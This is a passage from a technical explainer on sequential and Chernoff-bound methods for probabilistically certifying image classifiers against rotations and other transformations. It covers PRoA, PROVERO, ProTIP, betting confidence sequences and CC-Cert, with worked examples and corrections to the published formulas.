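An engineer who fixes the number of rotations in advance has to guess how many to draw. At a tolerance of 5% and an error level of $10^{-4}$, 180 rotations without a failure are enough for a certificate. A classifier that fails on 2% of rotations is well within the tolerance but has only a 2.6% chance of passing 180 rotations without a failure, so it needs a larger sample. That larger sample would be wasted on a classifier that fails half the time. However, recomputing the bound after each rotation and stopping once it drops below the tolerance invalidates the bound.

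### Why repeated checks add up

Suppose the tolerance and the error level are both 5%, and the true failure probability is a hair above 5%, so that any certificate would be false. The Clopper-Pearson bound drops below the tolerance at the 59th rotation if none has failed, at the 93rd if one has, at the 124th if two have and at the 153rd if three have. A false certificate at the 59th rotation has probability $0.95^{59} = 4.8\%$, which is within the limit. If the engineer carries on after a failure, there is a second chance at the 93rd rotation. It comes off if exactly one of the first 59 rotations fails and none of the next 34 do:

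$$59 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^{58} \times 0.95^{34} \approx 0.151 \times 0.175 \approx 2.6\%.$$

The total is now 7.5%. It reaches 9.3% at the 124th rotation and 10.6% at the 153rd. Each check on its own stays within the 5% limit, but the total exceeds it because the engineer stops at whichever check looks good.

Checking Hoeffding's bound after every sample puts no useful limit on the total chance of error. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, proved that a sum of random steps with mean zero eventually crosses any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, which is the form of Hoeffding's bound. When they simulated 1,000 such sums, about a quarter crossed the 5% Hoeffding bound within 100,000 steps.

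### A bound that holds at every sample size

A bound survives every stopping rule only if it is unlikely to fail at any sample size at all, because one possible rule is to stop the first time it fails. Let $S_n$ be the sum of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, each with its mean subtracted. The adaptive Hoeffding inequality of Zhao and colleagues uses the boundary

$$f(n) = \sqrt{n\,\big(a\ln(\log_c n + 1) + b\big)}, \qquad c > 1,\; a > c/2,\; b > 0,$$

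and limits the chance of ever crossing it:

$$\Pr\big[S_n \ge f(n) \text{ for some } n\big] \le \zeta(2a/c)\,e^{-2b/c}, \qquad \zeta(s) = \sum_{k\ge1} k^{-s}.$$

To see where this comes from, cut the sample sizes into blocks, with block $k$ running from $c^k$ to $c^{k+1}$. Hoeffding's inequality has a version that covers the largest value of the sum up to a given time, and not only its final value. The chance of crossing the boundary inside block $k$ is therefore at most

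$$\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2f(c^k)^2}{c^{k+1}}\Big) = (k+1)^{-2a/c}\,e^{-2b/c}.$$

Adding this up over all blocks gives the result, and the sum is finite because $a > c/2$. The double-logarithm term makes the contributions of later blocks small enough for the sum to converge. This term grows very slowly, rising from 2.6 at a thousand samples to 3.0 at a million with the recommended values $a = 0.6$ and $c = 1.1$.

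None of the 1,000 simulated sums crossed this boundary. The boundary is also not much larger than necessary, at least for results that behave like coin tosses. When Zhao and colleagues halved it, their test for the sign of a mean ran about four times faster, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%.

### The three verdicts of PRoA

Zhang and colleagues built PRoA, short for Probabilistic Robustness Assessment, on this inequality. For each random rotation it records a 1 if the discrepancy $Z$ is below the margin $d$, which guarantees that the label stays the same, and a 0 otherwise. Let $\hat\mu$ be the share of ones after $n$ rotations. With the recommended constants, and with the error level covering deviations in both directions, $\hat\mu$ stays within

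$$r(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\alpha)}{n}}$$

of the true share at every $n$, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. PRoA draws a batch of rotations, updates $\hat\mu$ and $r(n)$, and applies these rules:

- If $\hat\mu - r(n) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, it certifies the photograph.
- If $\hat\mu + r(n) < 1 - \varepsilon$, it rejects the photograph.
- Otherwise it draws another batch, until it reaches a cap on the number of samples and stops without a verdict.

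The cap is necessary because a photograph whose true share lies very close to $1-\varepsilon$ could keep the procedure running almost indefinitely.

A rejection shows that $Z$ reaches $d$ on more than 5% of rotations, but some of these rotations may not change the label. In the earlier example with 0.80 for "cat" and $d = 0.35$, a rotation that lowers "cat" to 0.40 and spreads the rest thinly over the other classes counts against the photograph, even though "cat" is still the top class.

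### What the freedom to stop costs

If no rotation fails, PRoA certifies once $r(n) \le \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, this takes 3,827 rotations, 21 times as many as the fixed Clopper-Pearson test. The table compares several ways to reach the same certificate, also with no failures.

| Method | When it may stop | Rotations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | at one size fixed in advance | 180 |
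| Betting, Voráček's version | any time | 245 |
| Clopper-Pearson with a split error level | at powers of two | 512 |
| Hoeffding | at one size fixed in advance | 1,843 |
| Hoeffding with a union bound | any time up to 10,000 | 3,685 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding (PRoA) | any time | 3,827 |

Most of the gap between 180 and 3,827 samples comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ten times as many samples as Clopper-Pearson even at a fixed sample size. Allowing sampling to stop at any time then roughly doubles the number.

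The union bound in the table is the simplest fix. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it, the certifier divides $\alpha$ by the maximum number of samples it would draw and uses the ordinary Hoeffding bound at each step. With a maximum of 10,000, this works as well as PRoA's radius, which is better only when the maximum is much higher.

The betting method does far better. With no extra work, the betting game from the previous chapter produces a confidence sequence, which is a sequence of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The gambler's chance of ending with $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality, so is the chance of *ever* having that much. The certifier may therefore check after every rotation.

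Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, lets the gambler split the money between "failure" and "no failure" according to the failure rate so far, which the gambler estimates as $(s + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $s$ failures in $n$ samples. After $n$ clean samples, the gambler who bets against a failure probability of $m$ has about

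$$\frac{(1-m)^{-n}}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

units. The numerator is what an all-or-nothing gambler would have. The division by $\sqrt{\pi n}$ is the price of keeping some money back for failures, and it accounts for the difference between 180 and 245.

Early stopping saves the most work on bad classifiers. If every rotation fails, PRoA rejects after 10 samples, and if half of them fail, after about 45. PRoA is much less efficient on classifiers that are good but imperfect. At a steady 2% failure rate, it needs about 10,700 rotations to certify a tolerance of 5%, while Voráček's method needs roughly 1,100.

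### PRoA's experiments in 2022

Zhang and colleagues compared PRoA with two other methods. The first is SRC, by Huang and colleagues (2021), a sampling method for pixel noise that Zhang and colleagues adapted to other transformations. The second is the Agresti-Coull interval, a textbook approximation for proportions. The table gives the results for an ordinarily trained network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$. "Random" is the accuracy under random transformations, and "grid" is the accuracy when a grid search looks for a transformation that makes the network misclassify the image.

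| Transformation | Random | Grid | SRC certified | PRoA certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 76.8% | 26.9% | 24.8% | 32.0% |
| Shift up to 30% | 89.6% | 62.8% | 66.6% | 79.4% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 67.1% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 92.7% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

PRoA certifies more images than pass the grid search, which would be impossible for a worst-case certificate. If the classifier gets an image wrong on 2% of scalings, the grid search is likely to find one of those errors and reject the image, but PRoA can still certify it because 2% is within its 5% tolerance.

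Small differences between the methods mean little. For an adversarially trained network under brightness and contrast changes, the share of images certified was 35.7% at an error level of $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and 38.1% at the stricter $\alpha = 10^{-15}$. A stricter level cannot certify more images from the same samples, so shifts of two or three points must come from something else, such as fresh random draws.

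In a separate comparison on 500 images, with $\alpha = 10^{-10}$ and a cap of 10,000 samples, PRoA certified 434, rejected 52 and reached no verdict on 14. SRC reached no verdict on 82, and PRoA reached one on 80 of those. But PRoA rejected 32 images that SRC had certified. Chance is very unlikely to explain these disagreements at an error level of $10^{-10}$. They could come from PRoA's stricter definition of failure, which counts large changes in probability even when the label stays the same.

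Zhang and colleagues tested four pretrained networks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with seven transformations each. At $\alpha = 10^{-10}$, PRoA certified the most images or tied for the most in 25 of the 28 cases. For MobileNetV2 under changes of brightness and contrast, it certified 62% of images, compared with 54% for SRC and 47% for Agresti-Coull. PRoA was usually slower. For ResNetV2-50 under rotation, it took an average of 15.8 seconds and 5,820 samples per image, compared with 9.7 seconds for SRC. Under blur, where PRoA certified only 17% of images and could reject many of the others early, it took 6.7 seconds and 2,420 samples, compared with 10.4 seconds for SRC.

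The choice of inequality matters more here than the stopping rule. At $\alpha = 10^{-10}$, PRoA cannot certify an image before about 6,900 samples, even if none of them fail. A Clopper-Pearson test with a fixed 5,820 samples per image would certify an image with up to 190 failures. PRoA used that many samples per image on average when testing ResNetV2-50 against rotations.

### PROVERO: easy questions first

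PROVERO, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, saves samples in another way. It decides between $p \le \varepsilon$ and $p > \varepsilon + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small gap. Estimating $p$ to within $\eta/2$ would be enough to decide, but by their formula this takes $12\ln(1/\alpha)/\eta^2$ samples, or 55 million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. That precision is unnecessary if $p$ is actually 0.3, far above both thresholds.

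PROVERO therefore begins with coarser tests. Each test has two thresholds $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ and draws

$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2 - \theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha'}$$

samples, so widely separated thresholds make for a cheap test. It then compares the observed share of failures with a cut-off between the two thresholds. A share below the cut-off is evidence against $p > \theta_2$, and a share above it is evidence against $p \le \theta_1$. When both thresholds lie at or below $\varepsilon$, the first outcome settles the question with a "Yes". When both lie at or above $\varepsilon+\eta$, the second settles it with a "No". The first tests use the intervals from 0 to $\varepsilon$ and from $\varepsilon+\eta$ to 1. PROVERO halves the intervals after each undecided round, keeping the end nearest to $\varepsilon$, and finishes with the expensive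 test between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon+\eta$. The error level $\alpha'$ of each test is $\alpha$ divided by the maximum number of tests. In the example with $p = 0.3$, PROVERO answers "No" after 4,246 samples.

Across 38 networks for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, Baluta and colleagues report 27 to 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation. The largest reduction was for the digit networks at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, where the median was 83,121 samples per image. The ten tests that can only return "No" and the final test add up to 83,122 samples, so the typical image went through all of them. The first ten used 53,557 samples without reaching a decision. A "Yes" from the final test rules out only $p > 0.0011$, eleven times the nominal threshold. Clopper-Pearson reaches the same conclusion after 4,185 samples without a failure, so the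 factor of 687 is mostly due to the baseline using far more samples than necessary.

The early "No" answers also have a flaw. They rely on the inequality

$$\Pr[\hat p \ge p + \eta] \le e^{-N\eta^2/(3p)},$$

which Baluta and colleagues state for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1, although it holds in general only for $\eta \le p$. With $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, one of their ImageNet settings, the first test draws about 16 samples and returns "No" after a single failure. An image with $p = 0.001$ meets the threshold, but it fails this test with probability 1.6%, above the promised 1%. The mistake is on the safe side. "Yes" answers use the inequality for the other tail, which holds without this restriction.

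### ProTIP: when a single test is expensive

One run of an image classifier shows whether a rotation changed the label. But a text-to-image model returns a different picture each time, even for the same prompt, so one run cannot show whether a typo in the prompt did any harm. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) handles this with one sequential procedure inside another.

The inner procedure generates pictures from the original prompt and from the misspelt one, then uses the image-and-text model CLIP to score how well each picture matches the original prompt. It compares the two sets of scores in up to five stages, stopping early if the misspelt prompt clearly does worse or if a clear difference has become unlikely. The outer procedure treats each result as a 0 or 1 and applies PRoA's radius. The prompt passes once the lower bound on the share of harmless misspellings reaches a target.

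For one prompt given to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with errors in 10% of the words, the inner procedure classified 347 of 400 misspellings as harmless. It classified 246 of these at the first stage, using a fifth of the full computation.

The outer results do not match the published formula. In one example, the procedure passes a prompt at a target of 0.8 after 78 misspellings. At $n = 78$ the radius is above 0.22 at any confidence level, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0.78 even if every misspelling is harmless. The experiments must have used a smaller radius than the one in the theorem. The guarantee also concerns the verdicts of the inner test, which has its own error rates. A misspelling counts as harmless when the test finds no significant difference, so the test can miss a small but real difference.

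### Anytime-valid certificates in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied confidence sequences to related problems. Voráček had already shown that they save samples in randomized smoothing, where the task is also to decide whether a probability passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, at the smallest of three radii, the betting method needed 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier scheme that tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses betting when the outputs are class probabilities instead of labels.

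Like PROVERO, *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests whether $p \le \varepsilon$ or $p > \varepsilon + \eta$, here for networks that a compiler has optimised. Its bounds stay valid across repeated checks, and it returns no verdict if it reaches a cap on the samples before the bounds establish either answer.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) monitors a control system and tests a whole grid of candidate safety margins at once. The gambler's money is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose mean is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Certifying one margin also certifies every larger one, so the method does not need a union bound, which would multiply the error level by $M$ for $M$ candidates. The same argument applies to the tolerance of a classifier, so an engineer can read the smallest tolerance that the data support from a single confidence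 sequence, without dividing $\alpha$ among the candidates.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a network's inner workings, still uses Hoeffding's inequality. It gives the $n$-th check an error level proportional to $1/n^2$. With this schedule, the certificate in the table above would take about 5,500 clean samples.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a method that asks an AI agent the same question repeatedly and is meant to stop once its most frequent answer is certain. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the Hoeffding-based rule cannot stop before 53 identical answers, so it never saves any of the 20 samples in the budget. A betting rule could stop sooner. The first answer becomes the candidate, and a gambler who starts with one unit repeatedly bets half the money, at even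 odds, that the next answer will agree with it. Sampling stops when the gambler has at least 20 units. If the candidate's true share is one half or less, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Eight agreements in a row turn one unit into $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, so nine identical answers are enough.

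## How does the Chernoff-Cramér certificate use the classifier's output probabilities?

CC-Cert, the method of Pautov and colleagues, uses two inequalities. One relates wrong labels to the discrepancy $Z$ and the margin $d$, and the other is a Chernoff bound on $Z$. The certifier estimates that bound from sampled rotations.

### The margin lemma

Let $f_j(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $j$, and let $c$ be the correct label, which must also be the prediction for the original photograph. The discrepancy of a rotation by $\theta$ and the margin of the photograph are

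$$Z = \max_j \big|f_j(T_\theta(x)) - f_j(x)\big|, \qquad d = \tfrac12\Big(f_c(x) - \max_{j\neq c} f_j(x)\Big).$$

The margin lemma states that the label cannot change if $Z < d$. To prove it, take any rival label $j$. The rotation lowers the probability of $c$ by less than $d$ and raises that of $j$ by less than $d$, so

$$f_c(T_\theta(x)) - f_j(T_\theta(x)) > \big(f_c(x) - d\big) - \big(f_j(x) + d\big) = f_c(x) - f_j(x) - 2d \ge 0.$$

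The last step holds because $2d$ is the lead over the strongest rival. No larger threshold would work in general. For the earlier photograph with $d = 0.35$, a rotation that moves exactly 0.35 of the probability from "cat" to "dog" produces a tie.

The converse of the lemma is false, as the discussion of PRoA's rejections noted, so the lemma gives only an upper bound on the failure probability, $p \le \Pr[Z \ge d]$. Suppose another photograph gets 0.40 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so that $d = 0.05$, and a rotation raises "cat" to 0.60 and lowers "dog" to 0.20. Then $Z = 0.20$, four times the margin, although the rotation widened the correct label's lead. If every rotation had this effect, $\Pr[Z \ge d]$ would be 1 and $p$ would be 0, so CC-Cert could not certify the photograph even though the classifier would never fail on it.

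The class probabilities also allow a network to be trained for the certificate because, unlike a count of failures, $Z$ and $d$ change continuously with the network's weights. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) train compressed networks with a penalty that grows when $Z/d$ exceeds a chosen threshold, then use CC-Cert to certify them against changes such as fog or a smile added to a face.

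### From the discrepancy to a bound

The Chernoff bound holds because the function $e^{t(z-d)}$ lies above the step function that is 1 for $z \ge d$ and 0 otherwise. *Halving the bounds for the Markov, Chebyshev, and Chernoff Inequalities using smoothing* (2018) derives it by averaging both functions:

$$\Pr[Z \ge d] \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(Z-d)}\big] = e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \qquad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

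A rotation with $Z$ below $d$ should contribute 0 to this average but contributes a positive amount, and one with $Z$ above $d$ should contribute 1 but contributes more. Raising the temperature $t$ shrinks the contributions from rotations below $d$ but inflates those from rotations above it, so the best bound comes from a $t$ that balances the two effects.

Suppose that 99% of rotations give $Z = 0.10$ and the other 1% give $Z = 0.50$, with $d = 0.35$. The bound is then $0.99\,e^{-0.25t} + 0.01\,e^{0.15t}$. The table shows its two terms, rounded, at several temperatures.

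| Temperature $t$ | From small shifts | From large shifts | Bound on $\Pr[Z \ge d]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| 5 | 28.4% | 2.1% | 30.5% |
| 12.8 | 4.0% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

The lowest value is 10.9%, while the true probability is 1%. In general, the bound is a convex function of $t$ that equals 1 at $t = 0$, where its slope is $\mathbb{E}[Z] - d$. If the average discrepancy $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at least as large as the margin $d$, no temperature gives a bound below 1.

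He and Chen present the Chernoff bound as a tightening of Markov's inequality, $\Pr[Z \ge d] \le \mathbb{E}[Z]/d$. It is tighter in this example, where Markov's inequality gives 29.7%, but not always. Consider an overconfident network whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. The margin is about 0.5, and $Z$ is either about 0 or, with some probability $q$, about 1. The best Chernoff bound is then

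$$\min_{t>0}\Big[(1-q)e^{-t/2} + q\,e^{t/2}\Big] = 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

for $q$ below one half. At $q = 1\%$ this is 19.9%, while Markov's inequality gives 2%. To certify such a network at a tolerance of 0.001, the Chernoff bound requires $q$ to be below $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

Powers of $Z$ can replace the exponential. For every whole number $r$, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr[Z \ge d] \le \mathbb{E}[Z^r]/d^r$, and the best of these bounds is never worse than the best Chernoff bound. Expanding both exponentials in $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]/e^{td}$ as power series gives a ratio of two sums with positive terms. That ratio cannot be smaller than the smallest ratio of matching terms, and the ratios of matching terms are $\mathbb{E}[Z^r]/d^r$. In the example with 1% large shifts, the fourth power gives a bound of 4.8% instead of 10.9%.

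One can also avoid the loss in the margin lemma. Let $L$ be the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival after the rotation. The label can be wrong only if $L \le 0$, and the proof of the lemma shows that $L \ge 2(d - Z)$. Therefore

$$p \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tL/2}\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(Z-d)}\big].$$

The bound from the lead is at least as good as the bound from $Z$ at every temperature, and it uses the same network outputs. For the photograph whose "cat" probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, $L$ is always 0.40, and the bound falls towards zero as $t$ grows.

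### Why a sample average can be too small

CC-Cert estimates the expectation with an average over $n$ sampled rotations:

$$Y(t) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t(Z_i - d)}.$$

At a fixed temperature, $Y(t)$ is correct on average. A single batch can still give too low a value, which is common when a few large values make up much of the expectation. In the example at $t = 12.8$, a batch of 200 rotations contains two large shifts on average, and about 40% of batches underestimate the bound. About 13% contain no large shifts and give a bound of 4.1% instead of 10.9%, and another 27% contain one and give 7.5%.

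The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of $\ln Y(t)$ lies below $\ln \mathbb{E}[Y(t)]$. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is therefore too low even when averaged over many repetitions. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) explains this bias for a risk measure of the same form, the logarithm of an expected exponential.

Minimising over $t$ also adds a downward bias. The minimum of $Y(t)$ is at most its value at any particular temperature, so the average minimum is at most the smallest expectation of $Y(t)$. The bias is large in a batch without large shifts, where $Y(t) = e^{-0.25t}$ keeps falling as the temperature rises. At $t = 10{,}000$ it equals $e^{-2500}$, which a computer rounds to zero, although the true probability is 1%. The same happens in any batch where all the discrepancies stay clearly below $d$.

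Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, trace this behaviour to the largest value in the sample, which dominates a sum of exponentials at high temperature. The sample then gives little information about the expectation unless it includes the values that contribute most to it at that temperature. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) proves that the sample average of the exponentials converges to the true moment generating function as the sample grows. But the number of samples needed for a given accuracy depends on $t$.

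### The CC-Cert algorithm

Pautov and colleagues draw several batches and keep the largest result to guard against low averages. The procedure for a correctly classified photograph is as follows.

1. Run the network on the original photograph and compute $d$.
2. Draw $k$ independent batches of $n$ rotations each, and compute the discrepancy $Z_{ji}$ of rotation $i$ in batch $j$.
3. In each batch, compute the average exponential at every temperature on a grid and keep the smallest value.
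4. Take the largest of the $k$ batch values and divide it by the slack factor $\delta$, a number slightly below 1.

The result is

$$U = \frac1\delta\,\max_{1\le j\le k}\;\min_{t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t(Z_{ji}-d)},$$

and the photograph earns a certificate at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $U < \varepsilon$. Pautov and colleagues use $n = 200$, $k = 30$ and $\delta = 0.9$. He and Chen use 10 batches of 100 with the same slack factor, and a grid of 500 temperatures spaced logarithmically from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$. A fine grid is cheap because every temperature uses the same discrepancies, so the network runs only $nk$ times.

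Taking the largest batch value makes the certificate conservative. In the running example, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 30 batches contains five or more large shifts, in which case $U$ is at least 21%. The certifier could instead count how often $Z$ reached $d$ in the same 6,000 samples. If it found the expected 60 occurrences, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 1.5% at 99.9% confidence.

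### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem limits the chance that even the largest batch mean is too small. Fix a temperature $t$, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[e^{t(Z-d)}]$ be the true Chernoff bound at that temperature. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ be the batch means. The coefficient of variation $C_v$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. Then

$$\Pr\Big[\frac{\max_j Y_j}{\delta} < m\Big] \le \left(\frac{1}{1 + n(1-\delta)^2/C_v^2}\right)^{k}.$$

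The proof needs an inequality for a random quantity $W$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. For any $a > 0$,

$$\Pr[W \le m - a] \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}.$$

To derive it, add a number $u \ge 0$ to both sides of $m - W \ge a$, square them, and apply Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr[m - W \ge a] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(m - W + u)^2\big]}{(a+u)^2} = \frac{s^2 + u^2}{(a+u)^2}.$$

Choosing $u = s^2/a$ gives the stated bound.

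Now let $W$ be one batch mean $Y_j$. Dividing every $e^{tZ}$ by the constant $e^{td}$ does not change the coefficient of variation, so a single term has variance $C_v^2m^2$ and the mean of $n$ independent terms has variance $C_v^2m^2/n$. The batch is too low, even after division by $\delta$, if $Y_j < \delta m$, which means that it falls short of $m$ by more than $a = (1-\delta)m$. The inequality gives

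$$\Pr[Y_j < \delta m] \le \frac{C_v^2/n}{C_v^2/n + (1-\delta)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + n(1-\delta)^2/C_v^2}.$$

The largest batch mean is too low only if all $k$ are. The batches are independent, so the probabilities multiply, which proves the theorem.

With $n = 200$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $C_v = 1$, the term $n(1-\delta)^2/C_v^2$ equals 2. Each batch therefore underestimates with probability at most 1/3, and all 30 do so with probability at most $(1/3)^{30} \approx 5 \times 10^{-15}$. Pautov and colleagues state a weaker bound of $(1/2)^{30}$, which holds for $C_v$ up to $\sqrt2$. With He and Chen's smaller batches, $C_v = 1$ gives a bound of exactly 1/2 per batch and an error level of about 0.001 for all ten.

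Pautov and colleagues attribute the variance inequality to Paley and Zygmund, but it is usually called Cantelli's inequality. Readers who look up the Paley-Zygmund inequality will find a weaker result. With the same settings, it bounds the chance of underestimation at only 99% per batch, or 74% for all 30 batches. The paper by He and Chen also prints $C_v$ as the variance divided by the mean. The proof does not work with that ratio, which changes when every value is multiplied by a constant.

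### What splitting the sample buys

The same inequality gives $1/(1 + 60) \approx 1.6\%$ when applied to a single mean of all 6,000 samples. The table shows how the error level falls as the number of batches rises, still with $\delta = 0.9$ and $C_v = 1$.

| Batches | Samples per batch | Limit on the error level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 600 | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 30 | 200 | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
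| 60 | 100 | $9 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 6,000 | 1 | $1 \times 10^{-26}$ |

Splitting the samples into batches helps because the bound from the variance inequality falls only in proportion to $1/n$, while multiplying over batches makes the bound fall exponentially. But splitting also makes $U$ larger, because the maximum of many noisy means lies well above the true value. With 6,000 batches of one sample each, a single rotation with $Z \ge d$ pushes $U$ above 1 and makes a certificate impossible.

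Much of the pooled mean's apparent weakness comes from the inequality, which ignores the fact that exponentials are never negative. Let $X = e^{t(Z-d)}$. For $u \ge 0$ we have $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^2/2$. Putting $u = \lambda X$ into the Chernoff argument and choosing the best $\lambda$ shows that the mean of $N$ samples falls below $\delta m$ with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{N(1-\delta)^2m^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{N(1-\delta)^2}{2(1 + C_v^2)}\right).$$

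With $N = 6{,}000$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $C_v = 1$, this is $e^{-15}$, or $3 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of 1.6%. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.85 reduces it to $2 \times 10^{-15}$, about the same as for the 30 batches.

The pooled mean then gives the tighter certificate at a fixed temperature. When $C_v = 1$, each mean of 200 samples has a standard deviation of about 7% of $m$. If these means are roughly normal, the largest of 30 is typically about 14% too high, and dividing it by 0.9 gives a bound near $1.27m$. Dividing the pooled mean by 0.85 gives a bound near $1.18m$.

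*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) states a better-known version of this inequality for values between 0 and a limit $M$, with $Mm$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. This version does not require $C_v$, but $M$ can be very large here. A discrepancy can reach 1, so in the running example at $t = 12.8$, $M$ is about 4,100, while the mean is 0.109.

### The largest mean and the median of means

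Statisticians also split samples into batches to compute the median of means. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains why this helps when all we know about a distribution is that its variance $\sigma^2$ is finite. A pooled mean may then occasionally be far off in either direction, and Chebyshev's inequality is nearly the best possible guarantee for it. The median of $k$ batch means is much less likely to be far off. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of a batch of $n$ samples misses the true mean by more than $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the batch means do, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is at most $e^{-k/8}$.

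A certifier needs protection only against values that are too low. The maximum of 30 batch means is too low only if all 30 are, while the median can be too low if at least 15 are. If each batch mean has a 1/3 probability of being too low, these chances are $5 \times 10^{-15}$ and 4.3%. The maximum is safer because it is biased upwards, while the median stays near the centre of the distribution of batch means, which may differ from the true mean when the data are skewed. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) therefore gives separate bounds for the distance of the median of means from its own expectation and from the population mean.

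The median also discards exceptional batches, which helps when their data is corrupted but is harmful when they contain the failures. Suppose the large shifts in the example occur once in 1,000 rotations. About 82% of batches then contain none, so the median almost always comes from a batch without a large shift. The largest of the 30 batch values reflects a large shift unless none of the 6,000 samples contains one, which has a probability of 0.25%.

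Both guarantees assume independent samples and a finite variance. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) notes that the median of means can be computed without knowing a bound on the variance, though its error is larger than the best possible. The largest batch mean can also be computed without such a bound, but CC-Cert turns it into a certificate with a fixed $\delta$, and the certificate's error level depends on $C_v$.

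### The assumptions of the theorem

Theorem 1 rests on the following conditions:

- The certifier draws all transformations independently from the stated distribution.
- The network, $n$, $k$ and $\delta$ are fixed before the draws, and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1.
- All batches use the same temperature, chosen without looking at their samples.
- The coefficient of variation of $e^{tZ}$ at that temperature is no larger than the value in the formula.

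The variance is always finite, because $Z$ lies between 0 and 1. The theorem becomes a statement about wrong labels only if the classifier also labels the original photograph correctly and returns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same image. If those probabilities varied, $d$ would be random.

The published algorithm chooses the temperature separately in each batch, after drawing the samples. To account for this, the certifier could first take the largest batch mean at each temperature, then minimise over temperatures. By the union bound, the error level for a grid of 500 temperatures is at most 500 times the level for one temperature. With 30 batches of 200 samples, this bound is $2.4 \times 10^{-12}$ if $C_v$ is at most 1 at every temperature on the grid.

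The condition on $C_v$ concerns the unknown distribution of $Z$, and a sample that misses the rare large values will also make $C_v$ look small. In the example with 1% large shifts, $C_v$ is about 6.2 at the best temperature. The theorem then guarantees only that the chance of underestimation is at most 95% for a single batch and at most 22% for all 30 batches together. The actual chance for a single batch is 40%, which exceeds the bound of 1/3 that would hold if $C_v$ were 1.

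## What did experiments with the Chernoff-Cramér certificate report?

Pautov and colleagues tested CC-Cert on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared networks trained only on the original images with networks also trained on transformed copies, using two scores on 500 test images. The first, empirical robust accuracy, is the share of images that the network labelled correctly at every one of 20 parameter values on a grid, such as 20 angles. The second is the PCA, which they computed from 30 batches of 200 random transformations per image.

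For one network and one transformation, the PCA needs 3 million runs of the network, or 6,000 per image, while a 20-point grid needs 10,000 in total. At the speed of 10,000 copies per second assumed earlier, the PCA takes five minutes and the grid takes one second.

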